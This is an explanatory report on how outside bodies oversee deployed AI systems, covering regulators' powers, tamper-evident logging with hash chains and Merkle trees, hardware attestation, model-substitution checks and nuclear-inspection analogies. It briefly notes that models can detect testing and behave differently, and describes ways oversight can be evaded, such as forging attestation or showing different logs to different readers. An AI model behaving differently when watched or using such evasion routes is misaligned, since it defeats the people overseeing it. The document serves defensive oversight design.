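# Institutional oversight of deployed AI systems: how authority can be kept, checked and handed on

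## What it means to oversee an AI system after release

Overseeing an AI system after release means watching what the system does once people depend on it, judging whether what it does is acceptable, and changing or stopping the system if it isn't. Regulators, courts, parliaments, outside auditors, professional associations and the staff who use the system every day all do some of this work. Their authority differs considerably, and a rule that relies on one of them to do another's job tends to fail.

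A deployed AI system usually involves two organisations, a provider and a deployer. The provider develops an AI system or model and places it on the market or puts it to use. The deployer, such as a hospital, bank or welfare agency, uses the system in its own work. Both terms come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, also uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and distributors. In automation research and ordinary speech, an operator is the person at the controls.

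A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Legislators need a definition they can measure, so California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A fixed threshold soon becomes outdated, so a state department must advise by January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the definition still fits.

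### The person at the screen and the body outside

Operator oversight means that someone at the deployer watches individual outputs and corrects them. Institutional oversight means that a body outside both the provider and the deployer can see what a system does, judge it, and order a change or a halt.

European law specifies what oversight requires of an operator. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the person in charge of a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, override it and press a stop button. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. For systems that decide access to essential services, these duties apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

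Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, makes a related distinction between people who can influence a decision while it is being made and people who correct it afterwards through reviews, audits and appeals. Reviewing decisions afterwards does not make someone independent. For example, a hospital's compliance officer may study months of results while being paid by the hospital.

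Governments have relied heavily on human operators to oversee algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares 41 policy documents, mostly laws, bills and official guidance, with research on how people work with such tools, and finds a poor fit. People defer to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to check it. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges did override their algorithms, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Explaining the recommendations is a popular remedy, but it sometimes increased people's trust in wrong ones.

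The evidence is more mixed than that list suggests. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on judges, reports an experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice, and a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments use artificial checking tasks, so they are weak evidence of how operators perform in real jobs.

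The case for outside authority should rest on limits that even excellent operators face. Suppose a welfare agency's AI system wrongly refuses 2 claims in every 100, nearly all of them from people with irregular working hours. A caseworker who handles 50 claims a day sees, on average, one wrong refusal a day, and it looks like an ordinary slip. Across the agency's 200,000 claims a year there are 4,000 such refusals, and anyone who can compare all the files can easily see the pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) accordingly separates real-time correction of single outputs from a systemic layer that works on aggregate data. But even a caseworker who spots the pattern cannot make the supplier retrain the model, or make her own employer stop using it.

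The person overseeing an AI system may well be blamed for harm she could not prevent. Green argues that human oversight rules shift responsibility from the agency leaders who choose a system to frontline staff with little power over it. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

Green's remedy, which he also calls "institutional oversight", applies before adoption. The agency must justify the system in writing, with evidence that any human checks work, and may use it only after public review and approval. This is sensible, but it cannot be all of institutional oversight, because systems change after approval.

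### Four powers

Descriptions of the outside body's authority usually start from the work of the scholar Mark Bovens. *LAAF* (2026) restates his account of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and consequences may follow. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) specifies that the explanation involves data about how the actor performed its tasks, the outcomes, and the procedures it used. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds that forums can demand changes from actors.

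Oversight can be divided into four powers. The power to see is the power to obtain evidence of what a system did, even if the provider does not want to share it. The power to judge is the power to assess that evidence against a standard and make an authoritative finding. The power to order is the power to require the provider or deployer to fix, restrict or stop the system. The power to sanction is the power to penalize anyone who breaks the rules or ignores an order. The last two are distinct, since a fine for past conduct can leave the system running, and an order has little force without a penalty for ignoring it.

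The welfare agency example shows what happens when a regulator lacks one of these powers. Without the power to see, the regulator learns of bad refusals only from claimants who complain, and many people, as Green notes, have neither the means nor the knowledge to ask for a review. Without the power to judge, it may hold all 4,000 files and still have no answer when the agency replies that a 2% error rate is within its own tolerance. Without the power to order, it can publish a damning report, but the system wrongly refuses another 77 people the following week. Some of them will win their individual appeals, but the rule stays the same. Without the power to sanction, it can issue an order, but the agency can keep asking for more time.

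Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a crude measure of how such gaps compound. The product is zero if any one of the rates is zero. If a regulator examines half of all decisions, spots 60% of the errors among them and gets 70% of those corrected, it has fixed 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21% of all errors.

Few bodies hold all four powers. Courts, agencies, auditors, professions and the press can all ask questions and pass judgement, but *No One to Blame* (2026) observes that they differ in the consequences they can impose, and its interviews suggest that enforcement is the critical bottleneck. Authority over AI is therefore usually divided among several bodies that have to combine their powers, as the national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office do under the EU AI Act.

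### Checking the system and checking the overseer

A body with these powers still has to show outsiders that it uses them well. Both the AI system and its overseer must be auditable, meaning that each leaves evidence an independent party can check.

In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which is whether people can follow how it reaches its outputs. Even if nobody can explain why a large neural network refused a particular claim, an outsider can still count the refusals, rerun the cases and demonstrate the pattern if the agency kept the inputs, the outputs and a note of the exact model version. Internal audits help a company improve its product, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard them as independent and rarely see the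 results. Outside audits vary in depth, so one proposal, the AI Assurance Levels, would grade them on a four-step scale of confidence.

The overseer needs the same treatment, which Laux calls "institutionalised distrust". Overseers may lack skill or have bad incentives, like an auditor who hopes for another contract from the company under audit. Good design assumes this in advance, just as a jury has twelve members partly because one of them might be corruptible. Laux's principles include written justification, fixed terms, collective decisions and transparency. For the welfare regulator, this would mean a record of what it asked for, what it received, which standard it applied, what it ordered and whether the agency complied. The record should also show when the regulator quietly closes a file. Laux concedes that the principles can conflict. For example, rotating auditors protects them from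 capture by their clients but loses experience.

### What makes deployed AI hard to see

A system that a regulator tested in March may be different by June. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines silent updates as changes that materially affect what users experience but are not publicly disclosed. A provider can make such a change without altering the model, by adding a safety filter or rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user types anything).

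Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on their public documents and on what ordinary access to their services reveals. Seven published quantitative safety results. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering requests is the one in the safety evaluation. For example, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers call dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. It does not specify which dated version produced the results. Only one rater did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence. The method covers only what companies let the public see, so a regulator with legal powers might find out more. Letting outsiders confirm which model is running seems technically feasible, since the hosting company Replicate already gives each deployment an identifier computed from its content.

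How often do such changes happen? Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to look. They sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or fragment of a word) in return, together with log probabilities, the scores that show how likely the model was to choose each candidate token. These scores wobble between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages. If a_i is the average score of token i in an earlier batch of replies, b_i its average in a later batch, and n the number of tokens, the test statistic is

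S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

To test whether a given S is surprising, one pools the two batches, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split produces a value at least as large. Over more than four months, hourly checks of 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models, found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Some of these may be harmless, because the test cannot distinguish a retrained model from new hardware. It also works only where the provider returns the scores, as 23% of reachable endpoints did on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services. Other changes are obvious. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the version of the chatbot Grok on the platform X ran three times in 2025 with an altered system prompt. The official accounts attributed two of these incidents to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

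One model can also be used in thousands of products, and it does not behave the same way in all of them. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to GPT-5 models by default, while OpenAI's own service does not. A finding about the welfare agency's system therefore only partly applies to a bank's system that uses the same model. A flaw in the model can still appear in both systems at once, without either the agency or the bank being able to see that the other has it too.

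Some of the most consequential use of AI systems happens inside the companies that develop them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes developers running highly capable models internally, sometimes in versions that comply with any request, and with access to code and infrastructure that no customer would get. Internal use produces none of the complaints, press coverage or outside research that follow a public release, and a regulator can hardly ask about a system it does not know exists. In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so it handles internal use separately. Large developers send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments of that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About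 Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still describes external oversight of internal use as limited.

Finally, models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how a system behaves in ordinary use than it appears to be.

### What the authority has to outlast

Authority over a deployed system is durable if it survives changes of model version, supplier, staff, government and institution.

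New model versions are the most frequent change that oversight has to withstand. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers its model to developers under the name "deepseek-chat", which stayed the same while the underlying model went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. An order that applied to one release would have lapsed within weeks or months, while an order that applied to deciding welfare claims would have stayed in force whichever model was used.

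Suppliers also make oversight harder. Anthropic retired its model Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A regulator who relied only on Anthropic's retirement notice would have wrongly concluded that the model was no longer offered. An agency that changes supplier can also lose the records of past decisions unless the old supplier is obliged to hand them over.

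Staff turnover is the hardest of the five to notice. If only one inspector understands how the welfare system works, and that inspector leaves for a better-paid job, the regulator can no longer use the legal powers it still has. Written files and trained successors are the obvious protection, but the regulator has to fund them even in years when nothing seems to be going wrong.

Governments can quickly undo oversight that rests on executive decisions. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. In January 2025, as Verma and colleagues recount, President Trump signed another that revoked existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and ordered a review of measures taken under the earlier order. Statutes are harder to remove, but legislators can postpone them. The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law delayed most of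 them to December 2027. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the duties were due to start.

The same law moved some supervision to the AI Office by extending its exclusive competence over systems built on general-purpose models to cases in which different companies in the same group make the system and the model. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that several member states had yet to appoint their own authorities in summer 2026, a year after the deadline. Whenever supervision moves between institutions, open investigations, evidence and standing orders have to move with it, or a provider gets an unintended fresh start.

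Nuclear power, aviation and medicine are the usual precedents for overseeing AI after release, because outside bodies have held authority over these dangerous technologies in daily use for decades. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. Aviation has long used automation within set limits. Manheim and Homewood cite flight guidance systems that crews may use only at specified altitudes and speeds and in specified weather. These arrangements may not have worked, and may not suit a product whose maker can alter it overnight, so each has to be judged on its record, including its failures.

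## Records that outsiders can check

The power to inspect a system is of little use if nobody kept records at the time. Suppose a claimant asks the welfare regulator in October why the agency's system refused her in March. The provider may have replaced the model by then, so running her claim again would only show how the current system handles it. The regulator needs a record made in March and a reason to believe that nobody has edited it since.

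### What to write down

A useful record of the refusal includes the exact version of the model and its system prompt, the claim as the system received it, the output, the time, what the caseworker did with the output, and the name of the person who authorised the decision. If the system looked up the claimant's earnings in another database, the record should also include that request (a "tool call") and the reply.

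An agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by calling other software, needs a fuller record because it can do harm through a sequence of steps that each look reasonable. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for every step. One records the action the model proposed and another the command that actually ran, so an investigator can tell a bad proposal from a good one that the software garbled. A third records the text the human approver saw, which matters if someone approved a step based on a misleading summary. The other five cover the results of automatic safety checks, the effects of the step, the material the agent had read, its software versions, and who delegated the task.

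This structure makes relevant entries much easier for investigators to find. In simulated incidents, a search of these records for safety-check decisions returned only relevant entries, while a text search of ordinary logs returned many irrelevant ones, with only about one in 77 of the entries returned being relevant. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. This is a real loss for investigators, since the reasoning is sometimes their best lead.

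Who authorised an action is often the hardest thing to find out. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared access keys. If a dozen agents share a key, a log can show that the key was used to approve a payment, but not which agent used it. When one agent passes a task to another, no standard in use can verify the whole chain of delegation back to a person.

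### What European law requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

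Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so a welfare agency whose appeals take a year should keep its logs for longer. If it kept them for only six months, a claimant who asked in October for a record from March would find that the agency had already deleted it.

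None of these duties applies yet. Under the amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The welfare agency could therefore run its present system without these logs for more than three years, and a bank's credit-scoring system of the same age might never need them. The regulation does let the AI Office act sooner in a particular case by ordering a company under its supervision to keep any data needed to assess compliance.

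Article 12 also does not require logs to be tamper-evident. A file that any administrator can edit seems to satisfy its wording. Technical standards could close this gap, but the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

### Chains and trees

A hash function makes editing detectable. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing one comma produces an entirely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one.

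A hash chain uses these fingerprints to link the entries of a log. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, starts from a string of zeros, L_0, and then computes for each entry e_j

L_j = H(L_(j−1) ‖ e_j)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Each value depends on every entry before it. If the agency rewrites its 500th refusal, L_500 changes, and so does every later value.

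An agency that altered an old record in a hash chain could recompute all the later hashes in moments. The regulator can catch this only if someone outside the agency holds one of the original hashes. If the regulator receives the latest hash every evening, those 32 bytes commit the agency to its entire history up to that day.

A chain is slow to check, since confirming one early entry means working through all the later ones. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing in pairs. With four refusals it works like this:

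1. The agency hashes each refusal, which gives h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. It hashes them in pairs: h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2) and h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4).
3. It hashes the two results together: root = H(h12 ‖ h34). It then signs and publishes the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that the third refusal is there, the agency gives the claimant's lawyer the refusal, h4 and h12. The lawyer computes h3 from the refusal, then h34, then the root, and compares it with the published root. She can do this without seeing the other three claims.

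Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Proving that an entry is in a log of one billion entries takes about 30 hashes, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes, while a complete list of the entries' fingerprints would take up 32 gigabytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains the older one unchanged, with new entries only at the end. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight, and the regulator has kept the old root, r4. The agency supplies h5678, the hash that covers the four new entries. If H(r4 ‖ h5678) equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Logs of other sizes can need a few more hashes, but the proof stays about as short as an inclusion proof.

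Keeping these records takes little time or storage. The full system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. At one event per claim, the welfare agency's 200,000 claims would add roughly 100 megabytes a year. On artificial workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering with no false alarms. This result follows from the mathematics, as long as the outside copy of the fingerprint is safe.

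### Two logs for two readers

These proofs guarantee that a log matches its root, but they don't guarantee that everyone has the same root. A dishonest agency could show claimants' lawyers a log that contains the wrong refusals and show the regulator another that leaves them out. Each log would pass every inclusion and consistency test against its own root. Kao proves a property called non-equivocation, but it means only that two different histories cannot end in the same value, so it doesn't prevent the agency from publishing a different value for each log.

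Independent witnesses can stop this. A witness is an outside organisation that keeps a record of the last root it signed. When the agency presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof linking it to the old one and adds its signature only if the proof is correct. Readers reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures.

The number of signatures readers require determines how many witnesses would have to cheat, by signing both of two conflicting roots, for both to be accepted. If readers require signatures from four of five witnesses, the two roots need eight signatures between them, so at least three witnesses must sign both. With n witnesses and a threshold of k, at least 2k − n must cheat. With a threshold of two out of five, none has to, because the agency could show one log to two witnesses and the other log to two more, and all four would sign in good faith.

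Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish their roots on a public blockchain, at a measured cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They argue that this suits companies in dispute that never agreed on a neutral party, but concede that an ordinary transparency log may be cheaper and simpler where an auditor is already in place. A regulated company usually already has an auditor, so witnesses should be enough. Some witnesses should also be independent of the regulator, because the regulator should keep the record of its own cases in such a log too.

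The web has used public logs of this kind for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate from one of many certificate authorities, and a careless or hacked authority can issue a certificate for a site whose owner never asked for one. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public logs, and the major browsers check for a log's signed promise to include them. The project's website describes monitors, run by companies or individuals, that read the logs and can compute the logs' proofs themselves. Laurie points out in a draft of the technical standard that anyone holding a signed promise can demand proof that the log includes the certificate, and that failure to supply it is evidence of misconduct.

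The precedent also shows that such a system can fail even when the records are public. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, one of the internet company's addresses, without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. The certificates were in the public logs, but as the SANS Internet Storm Center noted, Cloudflare had failed to spot them. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had abused them.

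A welfare log would be harder to monitor than a certificate log because benefit refusals are private. Certificates are public, and website owners know which ones should exist for their own sites. A claimant who checks her own entry learns nothing about the other 3,999, so someone with legal access to the entries would have to be paid to read them.

### What a log cannot prove

Even a perfectly monitored log may be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals, because their recorder protects only the events that reach it. Rhodes and Kang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Proof of Execution*. Their security proof assumes that every lasting action is recorded before it takes effect. They argue that the chance of this failing depends on how well the company runs its systems, and that cryptography cannot reduce it.

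Their remedy is to give only one component the credentials to act. If only the payment gateway can move money, and it acts only on recorded approvals, no one can make an unrecorded payment without bypassing the gateway. An outsider can also compare the log with records the agency does not control, such as the bank's list of payments or the refusal letters that claimants have kept.

An entry may also be false when it is written. If a caseworker spends four seconds on a claim and ticks "reviewed in full", the log will preserve that false statement unchanged. An attacker who takes over the machine can write false entries from then on, although earlier entries remain protected.

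Finally, an entry that names a model is only someone's claim that the model ran. Otsuka and colleagues point out that model cards, in which developers describe a model's training and test results, likewise do not prove that the deployed model is the one described.

### Proving which model ran

Attestation addresses this gap with hardware. When a protected area of a processor starts up, the chip hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. The protection slows processing modestly. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4 to 8% loss in throughput when they ran language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips.

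Attestation is weakened because the company under oversight usually has physical control of the machine, or rents it from a company that does. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack showed that equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract attestation keys from current Intel and AMD systems. An attacker can use those keys to forge the evidence. Attestation therefore protects better against a remote hacker than against a determined provider, unless someone else guards the hardware.

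A genuine attestation can show which program started, but Rhodes and Kang note that a program running in an attested environment can still take a series of actions that nobody authorised. Their system adds a signed permission for every action. In an early prototype on one machine, the overhead was about 2.7 milliseconds on a minimal task and 4.4% on batches of simultaneous work.

The alternative is to check the outputs. A verifier with a trusted copy of the model reruns a sample of requests and compares the answers. This is difficult because the same model produces slightly different numbers on different hardware, and its choice of words is partly random. DiFR, a method published by Karvonen and colleagues in 2025, handles the randomness by having both sides use the same random seed, so an honest provider's output should closely match the verifier's. They tested whether it could expose a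 provider that secretly serves a compressed, cheaper copy of the model. After 300 tokens, the method distinguished the compressed copy from the real model with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen dishonest sample was scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one more than 99.9% of the time.

Another method from 2025, TOPLOC, by Ong and colleagues, has the provider store a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. It made no errors in their tests, but these covered a limited set of models and substitutions, and a regulator should expect some errors at scale. If the method wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000, checking a million answers would produce 1,000 false flags, so a regulator should require a pattern across many answers before accusing a provider.

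Both methods need a trusted copy of the model, which is often the provider's most closely guarded asset. The log-probability test that Chauvin and colleagues ran on public services doesn't need a copy, but it can only suggest that something has changed. That may be enough for a regulator without access to the model to justify asking the provider what happened.

### Flight recorders

Duties to keep records tend to be delayed until someone has specified a recorder that works. Aviation has the best-known compulsory record, and American regulators took three attempts to require it. Twice in the 1940s they ordered airlines to carry flight recorders, then withdrew the rule because no suitable device was available. A third rule, in 1957, gave airlines until July 1958 to fit large aircraft that flew above 25,000 feet with crash-protected recorders of altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration.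 Similarly, the European Parliament lists late technical standards among the reasons for the EU's postponement.

The Australian scientist David Warren built a prototype cockpit voice recorder in the 1950s, but pilots objected that it would be used to spy on them. After an airliner crashed at Mackay in Queensland in 1960, killing all 29 people on board, the inquiry recommended recorders, and Australia became the first country to make cockpit voice recording compulsory.

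A modern flight recorder must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and 30 days under 6,000 metres of water. An AI log can instead be lost because its owner deletes it, goes bankrupt, or changes supplier. A second copy held by someone else protects against these losses, as the recorder's steel case protects against a crash.

The state that investigates an accident controls the recordings, and international rules restrict the use of cockpit audio for purposes other than the investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm. In the United States, investigators may not release the audio to the public, but they publish transcripts of the relevant parts. These limits made it easier for pilots to accept being recorded at work.

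Even this mature system has lost evidence by keeping recordings too briefly. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and recorded over the event before anyone switched it off. Later that year, Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recorders. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs carries the same risk. The risk is greater for the welfare agency because, unlike an aircraft accident, 4,000 wrong refusals may go unnoticed until long after the logs have gone.

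### The proof drill

If people open a log only after something has visibly gone wrong, they don't know beforehand whether it works. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by the technologist Kostakis Bouzoukas in The Regulatory Review, proposes testing records regularly. The regulator names one recent case in which an AI system influenced the outcome, and the organisation has to reconstruct the case from its records before a deadline. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work, with the deadline depending on the risk.

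The welfare agency's file would begin with a time-stamped record of the claim, the system's output, any change the caseworker made, and the final decision. It would identify the system in use that day, including the model version, instructions and settings, and show who had approved the latest important changes. It would give the source of the information that shaped the result, such as an earnings figure. It would also name the person responsible for review and list the checks that person made and anything the agency changed afterwards.

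Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a control weakness that the organisation must repair before a retest, not as proof of wrongdoing. He also limits the drill to cases in which the model's output changed a consequential step, so the organisation doesn't have to document everything.

The proposal is attractive because it is inexpensive and hard to satisfy with policy documents, but Bouzoukas illustrates it with a hypothetical company rather than a trial. Much would depend on who picks the cases. An agency would naturally pick tidy ones, so the regulator should choose, taking some from the witnessed log and some from outside it. A refusal letter kept by a claimant, for example, can be used to check whether the agency recorded her case at all, which no log entry can show.

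### Privacy and trade secrets

Detailed logs also create dangers. A welfare log contains people's earnings, illnesses and family circumstances, and anyone who steals it gets all of this information. A log of every caseworker's decisions is also a tool for monitoring staff.

Outsiders can check a log without reading all of it. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the tamper-evident part of the log holds hashes and basic details such as times and tool names, while the contents are encrypted and stored elsewhere. Each event has its own key, so an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot work out the others. However, all the keys for a batch of events derive from one batch key. Anyone who obtains that key can open every record in the batch, including a court that compels the agency to surrender it.

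Hashes can also leak information. If a record contains little more than a name and the word "refused", an outsider can hash likely names with that word until one matches, so the agency should mix a long random number into each record before hashing it. Even the length of a record can be revealing. Kao observes that an unusually long entry in a medical log may indicate a scan or a lengthy clinical note, and proposes making every entry the same size.

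When data-protection law requires a claimant's details to be erased, the agency can destroy the contents and leave the hash in place, so that the rest of the log still passes its checks. But the agency could use the same procedure to destroy an embarrassing file, so the log should also record each erasure, with the legal reason and the name of the official who approved it.

Providers make a similar argument about trade secrets, since a full record may expose system prompts, safety filters and details of the model. Bouzoukas replies that controlled access, redaction and structured summaries can protect sensitive material as long as a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. A provider can also publish a hash of its system prompt today and keep the text secret. If it shows the text to a regulator a year later, the regulator can use the hash to confirm that the text is the same. This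 works only if the provider still has the text, so the duty to keep records has to cover the prompt and the model as well as the log.

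## Inspection and access to the system itself

Even a tamper-evident log holds only what a company's software and staff put into it. To find out whether the entries are true and complete, an overseer has to compare them with the system, the developer's files and the place where the system runs. Nuclear inspectors have made similar comparisons for decades. International inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material into weapons, and American federal inspectors check that companies run their power plants safely.

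### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, verifies the promises that states make in their safeguards agreements, chiefly that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors start with the books. For each area of a plant, over the period between two stocktakings,

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg. It should then hold 510 kg. If the stocktaking finds 506 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for. In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, the unaccounted-for amount should always be zero, because staff can count the assemblies, and any other result needs an explanation. In a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, the amount is rarely exactly zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis has a small error.

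Whether 4 kg matters depends on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium, and at 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Losses of this size are hard to detect in a big plant. At plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1% when operators compare their records with their stock. If a plant handles 800 kg between stocktakings, that error is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. Suppose inspectors raised an alarm only when the measured shortfall reached three times the expected error, to avoid accusing honest operators. A real loss of 8 kg would then trigger the alarm about 2% of the time.

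Inspectors therefore supplement arithmetic with seals on containers whose contents they have already measured. Some seals have a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of fibre-optic cable and logs every opening, while simpler ones carry unique markings that inspectors can verify later. Cameras record the containers between visits. If the seal is intact and the pictures show nobody touching the container, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. A broken seal does not prove theft, so inspectors measure the material to check whether any is missing.

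The timing of inspections depends on how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three months for plutonium in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

For a long time, nuclear inspections focused mainly on material that governments had declared. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel it had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

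The IAEA responded with a plan to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it report on more of their activities, including uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, which can reveal past work with uranium or plutonium.

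The protocol changes what inspectors can conclude. According to figures from the early 2020s reported by Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use. For 45 countries with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. An AI inspector who examines only the products on a provider's list has the same limitation, since developers also run powerful models they have not released.

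### How many records to check

Inspectors can't measure every container or read every file, so they need to know how many to check. Suppose they pick n records at random from a total of N, of which d are false. Any particular false record escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all d escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Let β be the chance of missing every false record that the inspectors are willing to accept. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the IAEA's basic rule:

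n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

If 100 of 10,000 records are falsified, inspectors need to check about 295 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. They need about 2,590 checks if 10 are falsified, and 9,500 if only one is. Random sampling therefore catches widespread cheating with relatively few checks but needs far more to catch rare cheating, for which inspectors depend on tips and complaints. These sample sizes come from an approximate rule, which Krieger and Burr compare with the exact calculation in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*. For 10,000 records, the two methods differ by only one or two checks.

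The IAEA works out d, the number of containers tampered with, from the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. If a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, taking 8 kg means emptying at least four. Inspectors must check 106 containers for a 95% chance of finding an empty one. Someone more careful could take 0.2 kg from each of 40 containers. Fifteen checks would then be enough, but only with an instrument precise enough to detect that a tenth of the contents is missing.

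AI oversight has no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold, so a regulator has to decide how many false records would be serious, and it should do so before it samples. It also has to allow for inspectors missing some false records, because a caseworker's tick against "reviewed in full" looks the same whether or not it is true. If an inspector recognises only half of the false records she reads, she needs about 590 checks instead of 295. The regulator should draw the sample only after the agency has published the fingerprint of its log, so that nobody can alter the chosen files before they are inspected.

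### Inspectors with a desk at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They visit the control room and read its logbooks, watch tests and repairs, check that the company has fixed the problems it recorded, and listen to employees who have safety concerns. They do some of this work at night and on weekends. The inspectors usually live nearby, so the NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant staff and reassigns them after seven years at most.

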